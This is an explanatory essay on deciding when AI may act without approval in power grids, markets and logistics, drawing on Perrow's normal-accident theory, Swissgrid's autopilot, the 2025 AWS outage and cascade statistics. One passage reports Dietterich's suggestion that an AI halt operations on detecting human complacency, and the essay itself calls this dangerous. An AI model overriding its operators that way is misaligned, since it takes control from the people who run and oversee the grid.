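# Judging When an AI System Is Ready to Act in Tightly Coupled Infrastructure

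## What it means for AI to act in grids, markets and logistics

Power grids, electronic markets and logistics networks all depend on a steady stream of small operating decisions. People used to make nearly all of them, but software now makes many. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also used, mostly to give advice such as demand forecasts or repair rankings. In a few places AI acts, meaning that its output changes the state of the infrastructure before any person has approved that particular change. This matters because the infrastructure is tightly coupled, so its parts affect each other quickly and with little slack to absorb an error. People usually have time to question a wrong forecast, but they may not have time to question a wrong switching order.

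Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment *operational technology*. It includes substation breakers and railway signals, but not billing systems or office email. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025, warns that a model of a physical process can drift away from the real process over time, and that an AI system can bypass a safety process.

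### How the three systems work

Operators in a grid control room keep generation equal to consumption second by second and keep the flow on every line within its capacity.

A grid's frequency shows whether production and consumption are balanced, and in Europe it has to stay close to 50 hertz. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post for the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, describes how a poor weather forecast or a sudden change at a power plant upsets the balance. The operator then activates control energy, which is production or consumption that suppliers hold ready to adjust on request. Small forecast errors are expensive. The finance chief of the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper said in an article collected in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) that a one-degree forecast error has an effect of about 100 megawatts, and that emergency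 power on a very hot or cold day costs up to $100,000 an hour.

Line flows are harder to control because electricity divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties. A line that carries too much heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it, which shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. Operators can change the network itself with a switching order, which opens or closes a circuit breaker, usually at a substation, and so joins or separates lines. The power then redistributes itself almost at once. For an AI system on a grid, switching orders and the activation of control energy are both actions.

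A modern exchange is a computer that keeps an order book, a list of what participants will buy or sell and at what price. An incoming order to sell at the market price trades against the best bid, then the next best, until it is complete. Suppose the book holds bids for 2,000 shares at $20.00, 3,000 at $19.98 and 5,000 at $19.90. A program that sells 10,000 shares at once fills all three bids, at an average of about $19.94 a share. The latest price sent to every other program is now $19.90, and only lower bids remain. An AI system acts in this market by trading, and at electronic speed nobody approves each trade; people set limits beforehand and watch what happens.

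Logistics decisions are mostly about when to reorder stock and how to route it. A common rule is to reorder when stock falls to the amount that will sell during the delivery time, plus a reserve. A warehouse that ships 40 pallets a day, waits five days for a delivery and holds 60 pallets in reserve reorders at 260. If an AI system raises its demand forecast to 60 pallets a day, the reorder point rises to 360, and the supplier receives a surge in orders that may come from one busy week. Rerouting works faster. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that human railway dispatchers reschedule and reroute trains when a delay or a fault upsets the timetable, while traffic management software supplies live information and possible routes.

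### Capability, reliability, maturity and permission

The word "ready" covers several different things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Capability is what a system can do, such as finding a switching action that relieves an overloaded line. Reliability is how it behaves over repeated use, including on bad days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent system behaves the same way each time conditions are identical. Robustness is whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions depart from normal. A predictable system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety takes into account the consequences of failures as well as their number. The paper treats all four as independent of raw capability, so a developer who improves the model cannot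 assume that its reliability has also improved.

Maturity describes how far people have developed a technology and proven it in the kind of setting where it will work. A brilliant forecasting method that left the laboratory last month is immature, unlike a mediocre one with twenty years of service. Permission is a decision by a grid operator or a regulator, not a property of the software, and either can grant it to a poor system or withhold it from a good one.

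Swissgrid's Optimizer, which works out how much control energy the Swiss grid will need, went live in May 2024 as a decision-support tool that made recommendations for operators to decide on. By Steiner's account, operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. A year later, the tool became an autopilot, with its recommendations going straight into operation. The main change was in what the tool was permitted to do. Steiner traces the turning point to a joint meeting where the teams decided to "simply give it a try", and mentions no performance threshold that the tool first had to pass.

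A high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, is evidence for only part of the first of these four things. If an AI system clears the overload in 98% of simulated cases, that figure applies only to those cases in that simulator, probably with clean measurements. The average also weights a quiet afternoon the same as an ice storm, and the 2% of cases the system fails may be mostly ice storms. If the test never included a faulty sensor or a situation where the best move was to do nothing, the score doesn't measure how the system handles either, though both are part of the job. A general-purpose model's high scores in mathematics or programming are even weaker evidence of how well it would do this job.

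### Where AI advises and where it acts

In late 2026, power utilities still normally use AI for advice. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Utility Dive, October) that utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use. One expert told the outlet that most utilities would be unable to trace which information an AI system had used or explain the action it took. This is a problem for a company considering letting such a system operate equipment.

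Other accounts also describe AI as helping people run the grid. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a roundtable of some 70 executives and engineers from Europe and the United States. They saw the near-term opportunity as using AI to help operators and engineers work faster rather than replace them. AI mostly assists with decisions on Chinese grids too, according to Dialogue Earth. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes a US Energy Department programme that funds AI tools for grid operations and real-time operator support.

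The uses described above are only those that somebody has reported. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems because the actual extent of use "remains unclear", as quoted in Utility Dive. If a regulator with legal powers over these companies does not know how much AI they use, a confident national figure from anyone else deserves suspicion.

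Direct control does exist, and Swissgrid has the clearest public example. A machine-learning model forecasts the coming imbalance, and an optimiser then picks the cheapest mix from three kinds of reserve that differ in speed and price. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* says the system uses slower, cheaper reserve first and keeps the fast automatic reserve for critical situations. The software activates its choice, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for market participants, attributes 96% of activations to the autopilot. It gives an average forecast error of 51 megawatts, compared with 81 for human operators, and projected annual costs of €198 million, compared with €256 million. These are Swissgrid's own figures. In January, Swissgrid (2026) also reported that activations of the fast reserve fell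 by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, though the AI accounts for only part of that drop.

Mistakes in this form of control are fairly easy to correct. When the forecast misses, the autopilot can buy energy in the opposite direction. The slides show that these counter-activations rose by about a tenth under AI control, while total costs still fell. The slides also identify a risk from a new pricing rule, which from January 2026 gave Swiss market participants a reason to correct the grid's imbalance themselves. If they and the autopilot both respond to the same shortfall, the correction overshoots. The model had learned from two years of data under the old rule, and Swissgrid did not expect it to predict the new behaviour. Its good record was therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under the new rule.

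The Optimizer is a machine-learning controller that takes in numbers of a known kind and produces one kind of action, so engineers can list in advance nearly everything it might do. An agent built on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text) takes instructions in ordinary language, plans several steps and calls other programs to carry them out. This makes it flexible, but it also makes the list of possible actions very long. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90% of the Texas electric load, finds promise in language models as supporting tools under expert oversight. It also identifies limitations, including a shortage of training data from the power industry, a lack of safety guardrails and a poor fit with physical principles.

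Grid companies have so far kept language models in advisory roles. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, presented two examples in a webinar, neither of which operates a breaker. One answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms and has begun to suggest basic actions. The other, according to EPRI (2026), creates a group of agents that run grid planning studies after an engineer has approved the scope of work. VDE (2026) reports that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST built its GridCompanion assistant to support control-room staff without intervening in grid operations. In the Chinese city of Pinghu, a State Grid company used a model called Qihang to assist its human dispatchers, one of whom told China Daily (2025) that the model cut the time spent retrieving information by 30%. Santee Cooper plans to go further and have agents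 "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but it declined to tell reporters which processes.

Markets are further along than grids. Trading programs have placed orders without case-by-case approval for decades. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a study by an international association of grid engineers, calls the adoption of AI in finance widespread and cites worries there about the shrinking role of human judgment. Rail is somewhere between finance and the grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway, but the more ambitious idea of having many learning agents reroute trains together was still being tested in simulators.

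### An AI that reroutes power on a regional grid

A regional grid operator might want an AI system to relieve overloaded lines by changing how the lines are connected. Every five minutes, the system would read the state of the grid and either choose an available switching action or do nothing. It could not turn power stations up or down or cut off customers. It would make 105,120 decisions a year, so if 99.9% of them were sound, about 105 would not be. Most of those might have no consequences, but a 99.9% success rate would not be enough on its own to show that the system is ready to act.

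The system has to follow the *N-1 rule*, which governs nearly all grid operation. A grid with N elements in service (lines, transformers, generators) must be able to lose any one of them and stay within its limits. Suppose three identical lines feed a city, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and the city draws 210. Each line carries 70, but if one fails, the other two must carry 105 each. The grid therefore already breaks the N-1 rule, even though every line is below its limit, and the operator has to reduce the total to 200 or find another path for the power. The rule does not protect against two simultaneous failures, or against a calculation that starts from a false measurement.

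An AI system that relieves an overload must also check that the grid can still survive the next failure. It may not, because many useful switching actions separate lines that used to meet, which leaves fewer paths for power. Each candidate action therefore has to be checked with no failure and with every possible single failure. On a grid with 400 elements, checking 50 candidates takes 50 × 401 = 20,050 calculations, or about 67 a second to finish within the five minutes.

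The Dutch transmission operator TenneT already uses a tool, described in *GridOptions tool*, that looks for switching actions of this kind to relieve congestion. It plans for the following day and only advises. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it was the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, and it lays out evidence for and against several options so that the operator does more than accept or reject a single answer. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* confirms that such tools still only assist operators.

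Speed is one obstacle to going further. In a report on optimising network connections, NESO, the British system operator, found that a simplified calculation is good enough for overheating lines, but that existing optimisation software is too slow for use within the day, especially when it runs the full calculation that includes voltage. NESO also judged the available products a poor fit for control rooms. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports at least a tenfold increase in speed across TenneT's standard security processes. Faster checks would make a five-minute cycle more feasible, but would not settle whether the system should be allowed to throw the switch.

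That question is harder here than it was for Swissgrid. A mistaken purchase of control energy costs money, but a purchase in the other direction can usually correct it. An operator can also reverse a switching order, but power flows change as soon as the breaker moves, and a newly overloaded line may disconnect automatically before anyone can reverse the order.

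## Judge how tightly coupled the infrastructure is

Whether a bad switching order stays a small problem depends on both the AI and how much spare capacity, time and choice the grid's operators have left. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out tests for this that apply to any technology.

Perrow's starting point was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that the staff could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

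Perrow called this a *normal accident*, meaning one that grows out of unforeseen interactions between failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. Such accidents are rare, but he called them normal because the possibility is built into the system. Better parts and more careful staff therefore cannot rule them out.

### Perrow's tests

A system is tightly coupled when its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. It also has few buffers or substitutes beyond those built in beforehand. When a power line fails, for example, the operator can reroute power only through lines that already exist, whereas warehouse staff with a broken conveyor can move boxes by trolley even if nobody planned for it.

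*Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Perrow listed eight signs of it: parts sit close together, several parts depend on one shared component, subsystems connect to each other, substitutes are scarce, feedback loops run through the process, its controls interact, operators learn what is happening indirectly from instruments, and nobody fully understands the process. Perrow called the opposite *linear*, meaning that one thing leads to the next in an expected, or at least visible, order.

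One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew had no way of knowing that oil could reach the engine room, because no one had designed the ship to let it.

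Perrow charted systems by both properties. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are complex and tightly coupled, and he expected normal accidents there. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. Power grids, dams, rail transport and marine transport are linear but tightly coupled, so a failure can spread quickly, but people can usually understand what is happening. The chart therefore does not show that grid accidents are inevitable. It does not include markets, though Perrow's encyclopedia article suggests global financial markets as a recent addition to the list of risky systems.

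For the regional grid, then, the thing to find out is whether the AI would make a tightly coupled system more complex as well.

Safeguards can do this too. Each new part can interact with all the old ones. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and adding two backups raises that to 66. Most of the 21 extra pairs will never matter, but a designer has to think about them all. Perrow cites a Ranger spacecraft that reached the moon after a short circuit in a safety device had drained its power supplies. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a worse case, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow concluded that safety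 measures added afterwards cause a disproportionate share of accidents, and that designers should build them in from the start. This is a reason to be wary of installing the AI first and adding a safety filter later.

Perrow also thought that tight coupling and complexity require opposite forms of organisation. A tightly coupled system needs central control because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. A complex system needs local control because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. At chemical plants, he found operators overriding the central automatic system to shut down parts of the plant by hand. He saw the need for both forms of control but no way to have both at once. An AI that switches lines across a whole region is a form of central control, so it helps with speed but doesn't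 help a substation technician who notices that a reading looks wrong.

### A worksheet for the regional grid

The worksheet below lists Perrow's tests as questions. It includes illustrative answers for the regional grid, first with people making the switching decisions and then with the AI making them every five minutes. A real operator would have to supply its own answers. Substitutes appear in both of Perrow's lists but only once here.

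| Property | Question | People decide | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Can the decision wait? | Often, while an operator studies it | Five minutes at most |
| Coupling | Can the steps stop midway? | Yes, an operator can pause between breakers | Only if the software pauses too |
| Coupling | Is there another way to relieve the line? | Yes: switching, changing generation or cutting demand | The AI can only switch; operators keep the rest |
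| Coupling | Is there slack? | Yes, operators leave a margin | Less, if the AI uses the margin |
| Coupling | Can people improvise a buffer? | Rarely | Rarely |
| Coupling | Can someone else take over? | Yes, another trained operator | Yes, while operators stay in practice |
| Complexity | Can nearby parts damage each other? | Yes, at substations | Same |
| Complexity | Do parts share a point of failure? | Yes, measurements and communications | Yes, and now the AI model |
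| Complexity | Do subsystems connect? | Yes, including neighbouring grids | Yes, and now the AI's computers |
| Complexity | Are there feedback loops? | Some | More: the AI reads flows that its last order changed |
| Complexity | Do several controls interact? | Operators and protective equipment | Operators, protective equipment and the AI |
| Complexity | Do operators see the grid directly? | No, they read instruments | No, and they must also work out why the AI acted |
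| Complexity | Do people understand the process? | Mostly, since the physics is well known | The physics, yes; the AI's choices, less so |

The AI speeds up decisions on the grid, though power flows no faster than before. If an operator needs twelve minutes to notice and diagnose a bad order, the AI has made two more decisions by then, and both may be responses to trouble that order caused. When people made these decisions, their slowness gave the grid an unplanned buffer.

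Slack may disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. The city from the previous section has three lines of 100 megawatts each, so it can safely draw 200 megawatts under the N-1 rule. If its operators habitually stop at 180 and their measurements are 5% too low, the city actually draws 189 and is still safe. With the same error, an AI that treats the full 200 as available would let the city draw 210, and losing one line would then overload the other two. The AI would be following the rule as written, but the operators' habit had left room for measurement errors that the rule ignores.

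Operators also see less of what the system is doing. Perrow describes a false missile alert at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages formatted like real warnings, with the number of missiles set to zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip changed the zeros to other numbers. Staff knew what the equipment was supposed to send but had no screen showing what it was sending. Operators would have the same problem in a control room that displays the AI's orders but not the confirmed position of each breaker.

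The AI could also improve some of the answers. If it finds switching options the operators would have missed, the grid has more ways to relieve an overload. Overall, though, the regional grid stays tightly coupled and moves somewhat from linear towards complex.

### The October 2025 Amazon outage

DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, failed in Northern Virginia late on October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes ordinary automation and mentions no AI. But the software acted without anyone's approval, so the outage is a fair test of Perrow's ideas.

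Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its network addresses in a directory. Software called the Planner kept writing new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, running independently in different locations for resilience. Before starting work, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and then started a clean-up that deletes old plans. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its own old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service. The deletion also left the directory in a state no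 Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers relied on DynamoDB to keep control of each machine. When the database returned, the software had so many machines to reclaim that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers came into use before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks marked working equipment as failed, and the system took it out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off this automatic removal.

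Much of this matches Perrow's tests. The service ran three Enactors to be more reliable, and a single Enactor would have had no other to collide with. Many services depended on one database, and nobody could have intervened between the deletion and the first failures. Other parts were loosely coupled. Servers already running carried on, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. A sceptic could call the event an ordinary programming mistake, since a second check at the moment of writing might have prevented it. This objection is hard to answer using Perrow's theory, because almost any unforeseen interaction looks like a preventable mistake once somebody has explained it.

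The regional grid could have the same fault. Its AI reads the state of the grid, runs some 20,000 calculations and then sends an order. If a line fails during the calculations, the AI will have checked its order against an outdated state of the grid. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. A grid operator could disable its AI only if people were still able to do the work.

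### The objections to Perrow

The best-known reply came from researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, credits this work to Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators, whose cases included nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Karl Weick and two co-authors later described what these *high-reliability organisations* have in common. They look for failures and study near misses. They distrust simple explanations, always keep a few people who know exactly what is going on, and practise improvising. Anyone can raise an alarm and stop work. Weick also answered Perrow's dilemma about control by arguing that people who share a strong culture can make decisions locally and still act in a coordinated way.

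Organisations can easily lose these habits. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on Weick's work with Kathleen Sutcliffe, mentions some where front-line experts left or became discouraged, and others where executives overruled subordinates who knew more. An AI that takes over routine switching could cause a similar loss of expertise.

Dulac and colleagues reject the high-reliability argument, saying its main examples were never tightly coupled or complex. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte himself wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. This reply works less well for grids, which are tightly coupled. But Perrow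 classed grids as linear, so a well-run grid does not refute his theory either.

The same critics object that nearly any organisation still in business would meet Roberts's definition of high reliability, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. The grid AI would also meet it, because at 288 decisions a day it would have 30,000 chances to fail in its first three and a half months.

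Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system to see which school's theory explained them better, and found that the high-reliability theory did worse. Groups inside the system had protected their own interests, training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lesson. This account of Sagan's work is Perrow's, and Perrow was hardly neutral, but the high-reliability research does have a real weakness here, because a list of good habits is of limited help to an organisation whose members have reasons not to adopt them.

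Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected that Perrow's two properties are too vague to measure, and the texts support this objection. Perrow's chart puts marine transport among the linear systems, but the opening of his encyclopedia article lists it among the complex ones. He also writes that Chernobyl resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and was not a normal accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the same disaster as a case of components interacting badly while each worked as its designers had imagined. Perrow replies that researchers have since measured both properties in chemical plants, with results that support his theory. But that is only one industry, and someone filling in the worksheet for a grid shouldn't expect a colleague to give identical answers. Two people could fill it in separately and then discuss the rows where they disagree.

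Nancy Leveson, one of Dulac's co-authors, raises what is, for an engineer, the strongest objection to Perrow. She and her two co-authors agree with him that redundancy adds complexity, but note that it is the only safety measure he considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts, or install an interlock that makes a dangerous action physically impossible. They don't need to foresee every accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what might sink it. In Leveson's method, engineers map who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback returns, then search the map for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. Kroll and colleagues side with her. They think an added control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, but adds risk if engineers add it as an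 afterthought and let it stop matching the model. Perrow's advice to build safeguards in from the start is similar.

Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single systems whose parts have fixed connections, and that such systems may be only loosely tied to each other. Whoever fills in the worksheet should therefore first write down which system it covers.

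### What changes when the system includes AI

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2018 that AI systems are themselves prone to normal accidents. Dietterich concluded from the high-reliability research that AI should not be deployed where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. His example is police face recognition in South Wales, which over 15 events found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. A careful office might cope by checking every alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not. By this standard, a grid control room with trained staff on every shift is better suited to AI than most places. Dietterich also suggests letting the AI halt operations when it detects complacency in the human team. That would be dangerous on a grid, which has to keep running even when its staff are inattentive.

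Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, come closest to a usable procedure. To judge whether people could step in, they ask how long an output takes to have its effect, whether people can see the state of the system, how often anyone looks, and whether people can correct a problem once they find it. On the regional grid, outputs take effect within a few seconds. The control room always has staff, but they may not be watching the AI, and people's attention tends to fade as automation improves. Operators can correct a problem only if they can switch the AI off and still run the grid. Where they cannot, Williams and Yampolskiy want a backup that does not use AI.

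The paper also converts Perrow's chart into a table of risk. A highly coupled system has a medium risk of a normal accident if its interactions are linear, and a high risk if they are moderately complex. Based on the worksheet's answers, adding the AI moves the regional grid from medium risk to high. The grades are coarse, and the paper acknowledges that judging complexity is partly subjective. At medium risk or above, it recommends reducing complexity around the AI and adding central control. But according to the paper's own summary of Perrow, central control tightens coupling, so adding it could backfire on a grid that is already tightly coupled.

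Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organisations change over time. On this view, the high-reliability school is right while staff remain disciplined. Over the years, they drift from written procedure because shortcuts work, and nothing bad happens until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again. On the regional grid, that emergency might be an ice storm that forces operators to switch lines by hand for the first time in two years.

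*Unsafe at any AUC* refers in its title to the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model performs. Its main addition to Perrow is the argument that no such score can show that a model is safe, because safety depends on the whole system of equipment, people and incentives around the model. The grid operator therefore needs to judge the control room with the AI in it.

The paper also argues that disasters usually come from hazards that somebody knew about and the organisation did not act on, rather than from interactions nobody could have foreseen. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and the risk department changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A grid company under pressure to deploy its AI could treat an awkward answer on the worksheet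 the same way. Kroll and colleagues recommend that an organisation agree in advance which concerns will stop a project, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

### Where caution is due, and when it can end

The worksheet is most useful for comparing proposals. Its answers would show looser coupling for an AI that may act only on lines with plenty of spare capacity, and only once an hour, than for one that may switch anything every five minutes. An operator can see this difference before running any tests and can ask for stronger evidence about the second proposal.

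The operator cannot use Perrow's theory to decide when to relax. It gives no accident rate, and Perrow would expect quiet years from both dangerous and safe systems, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. None caused a comparable disaster because other necessary conditions, such as wind in the wrong direction or a nearby population, were missing.

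Good results from the AI would not loosen the coupling either, since the lines would carry power just as fast as before. To gauge the danger, the operator needs to know how often one failure on this grid leads to another. Outage records can help estimate that rate.

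## Estimate how far one error can spread

Most failures in a grid's outage records do not spread. In a *cascade*, each failure makes the next more likely, and a few cascades grow very large. The three described here either cut power to tens of millions of homes or made share prices fall sharply within minutes. AI did not cause any of them, though ordinary software contributed to two.

### Three cascades, step by step

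Soon after 2 pm on August 14, 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the area's main power lines sagged into overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss moved power onto other lines, and smaller ones near Akron began to fail. Just before 4:06, protective equipment disconnected a fourth main line because it registered the heavy flow as a fault. Failures then spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this chronology.

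The same task force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the affected area had 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

For about an hour, the operators could probably have stopped this cascade by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron, if they had known what was happening. After 4:06 it was too late. An AI that relieves overloads might have helped during that hour, but only if it had correct measurements.

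The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, left people far less time. The grid's voltage had already swung up and down in two episodes that day, and at 12:32 pm it began to rise uncontrollably, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Generators disconnect when voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. But some power stations also help hold voltage down, and lines that carry less power tend to push it up, so each disconnection made the next more likely. The Iberian grid then fell out of sync with the rest of Europe. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, all the demand in both countries, and full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

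ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published its expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout in March 2026. The panel found no single cause and listed factors including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how countries regulate voltage and rapid cuts in generation. Some of the interactions were hard to see from a control room. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage, which can happen even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits.

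The simplified calculation that NESO found adequate for overheating lines leaves out voltage. If the regional grid's AI relied on it, the AI could check every possible single failure, find nothing wrong and still send an order that starts a cascade of this kind.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, was faster still. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that an earlier sale of the same size took more than five hours.

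High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on the worst 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, when these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program counted all those trades as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

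The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and closed down 348. An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading helped stop the fall. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the lessons from the report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). One lesson is that high trading volume does not reliably show that a market has enough willing buyers. The selling program followed its instructions, but its designers had relied on a measurement that other programs could distort.

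### The propagation rate

Three disasters are too few to show how likely the next one is. Ian Dobson and other engineers estimate this with a *branching process*, a model first developed to study how family names spread or die out. Here, each failure is a parent, and the failures it causes are its children. The *propagation rate*, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

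One initial failure causes r others on average. Each of those causes r more, making r² in the next generation, then r³, and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

With r = 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of 2 failures in total, including itself. With r = 0.9 it leads to 10, and with r = 0.95, to 20. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and in practice a large cascade stops only when nothing is left that can fail. A small change in how heavily operators load the grid can therefore change the number of failures much more when r is near 1 than when it is low.

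*Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a simple version of Dobson's model that shows how r arises. An initial disturbance adds some load to every line, and each line that then fails adds a fixed amount to every surviving line. Suppose a grid has 400 lines whose spare capacity is spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit, and each failure adds 0.00125 units of load to every other line. That is enough to overload about one line in 800, so in a grid of 400 lines each failure causes about half a further failure on average, and r = 0.5. If operators run the lines with half as much spare capacity, the same added load overloads twice as many lines, and r rises to 1.

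Most of the danger comes from cascades far larger than average. Suppose r = 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes varies randomly around that average (following a Poisson distribution, as in the standard model). About 41% of initial failures then cause no others, but about 1.7% of cascades exceed 100 failures and about 0.2% exceed 300. If cascade sizes followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, only about 0.13% would exceed 100 failures and practically none would exceed 300.

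Bell curves arise when many small, independent effects add together, as with errors in a long series of measurements. Failures in a cascade are not independent, because each one weakens the grid for the next. A cascade that has reached 50 failures has 50 chances to continue. In this model, cascade sizes at r = 1 follow a *power law*, and a cascade of more than 40 failures is about half as likely as one of more than 10. Dobson's *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) found a pattern of the same family in real utility records of line outages.

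A grid operator can estimate r from records it already keeps, using the approach in *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015). A common method groups outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and outages within about a minute of each other into one generation. Suppose ten years of records on the regional grid contain 640 line outages in 400 cascades, including many cascades of a single outage. Then 400 outages were initial failures and 240 followed from others, so r = 240/640 = 0.375. The average cascade has 1.6 outages.

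This figure has several weaknesses. When two lines fail in the same storm, the method counts one failure as the cause of the other, though they may be unrelated. Power also divides unevenly among the surviving lines, so some failures are far more dangerous than the average. Most seriously, the records describe a grid run by people. If the AI uses the margin that operators left free, r may rise, and the old records won't show it.

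### How orders swell along a supply chain

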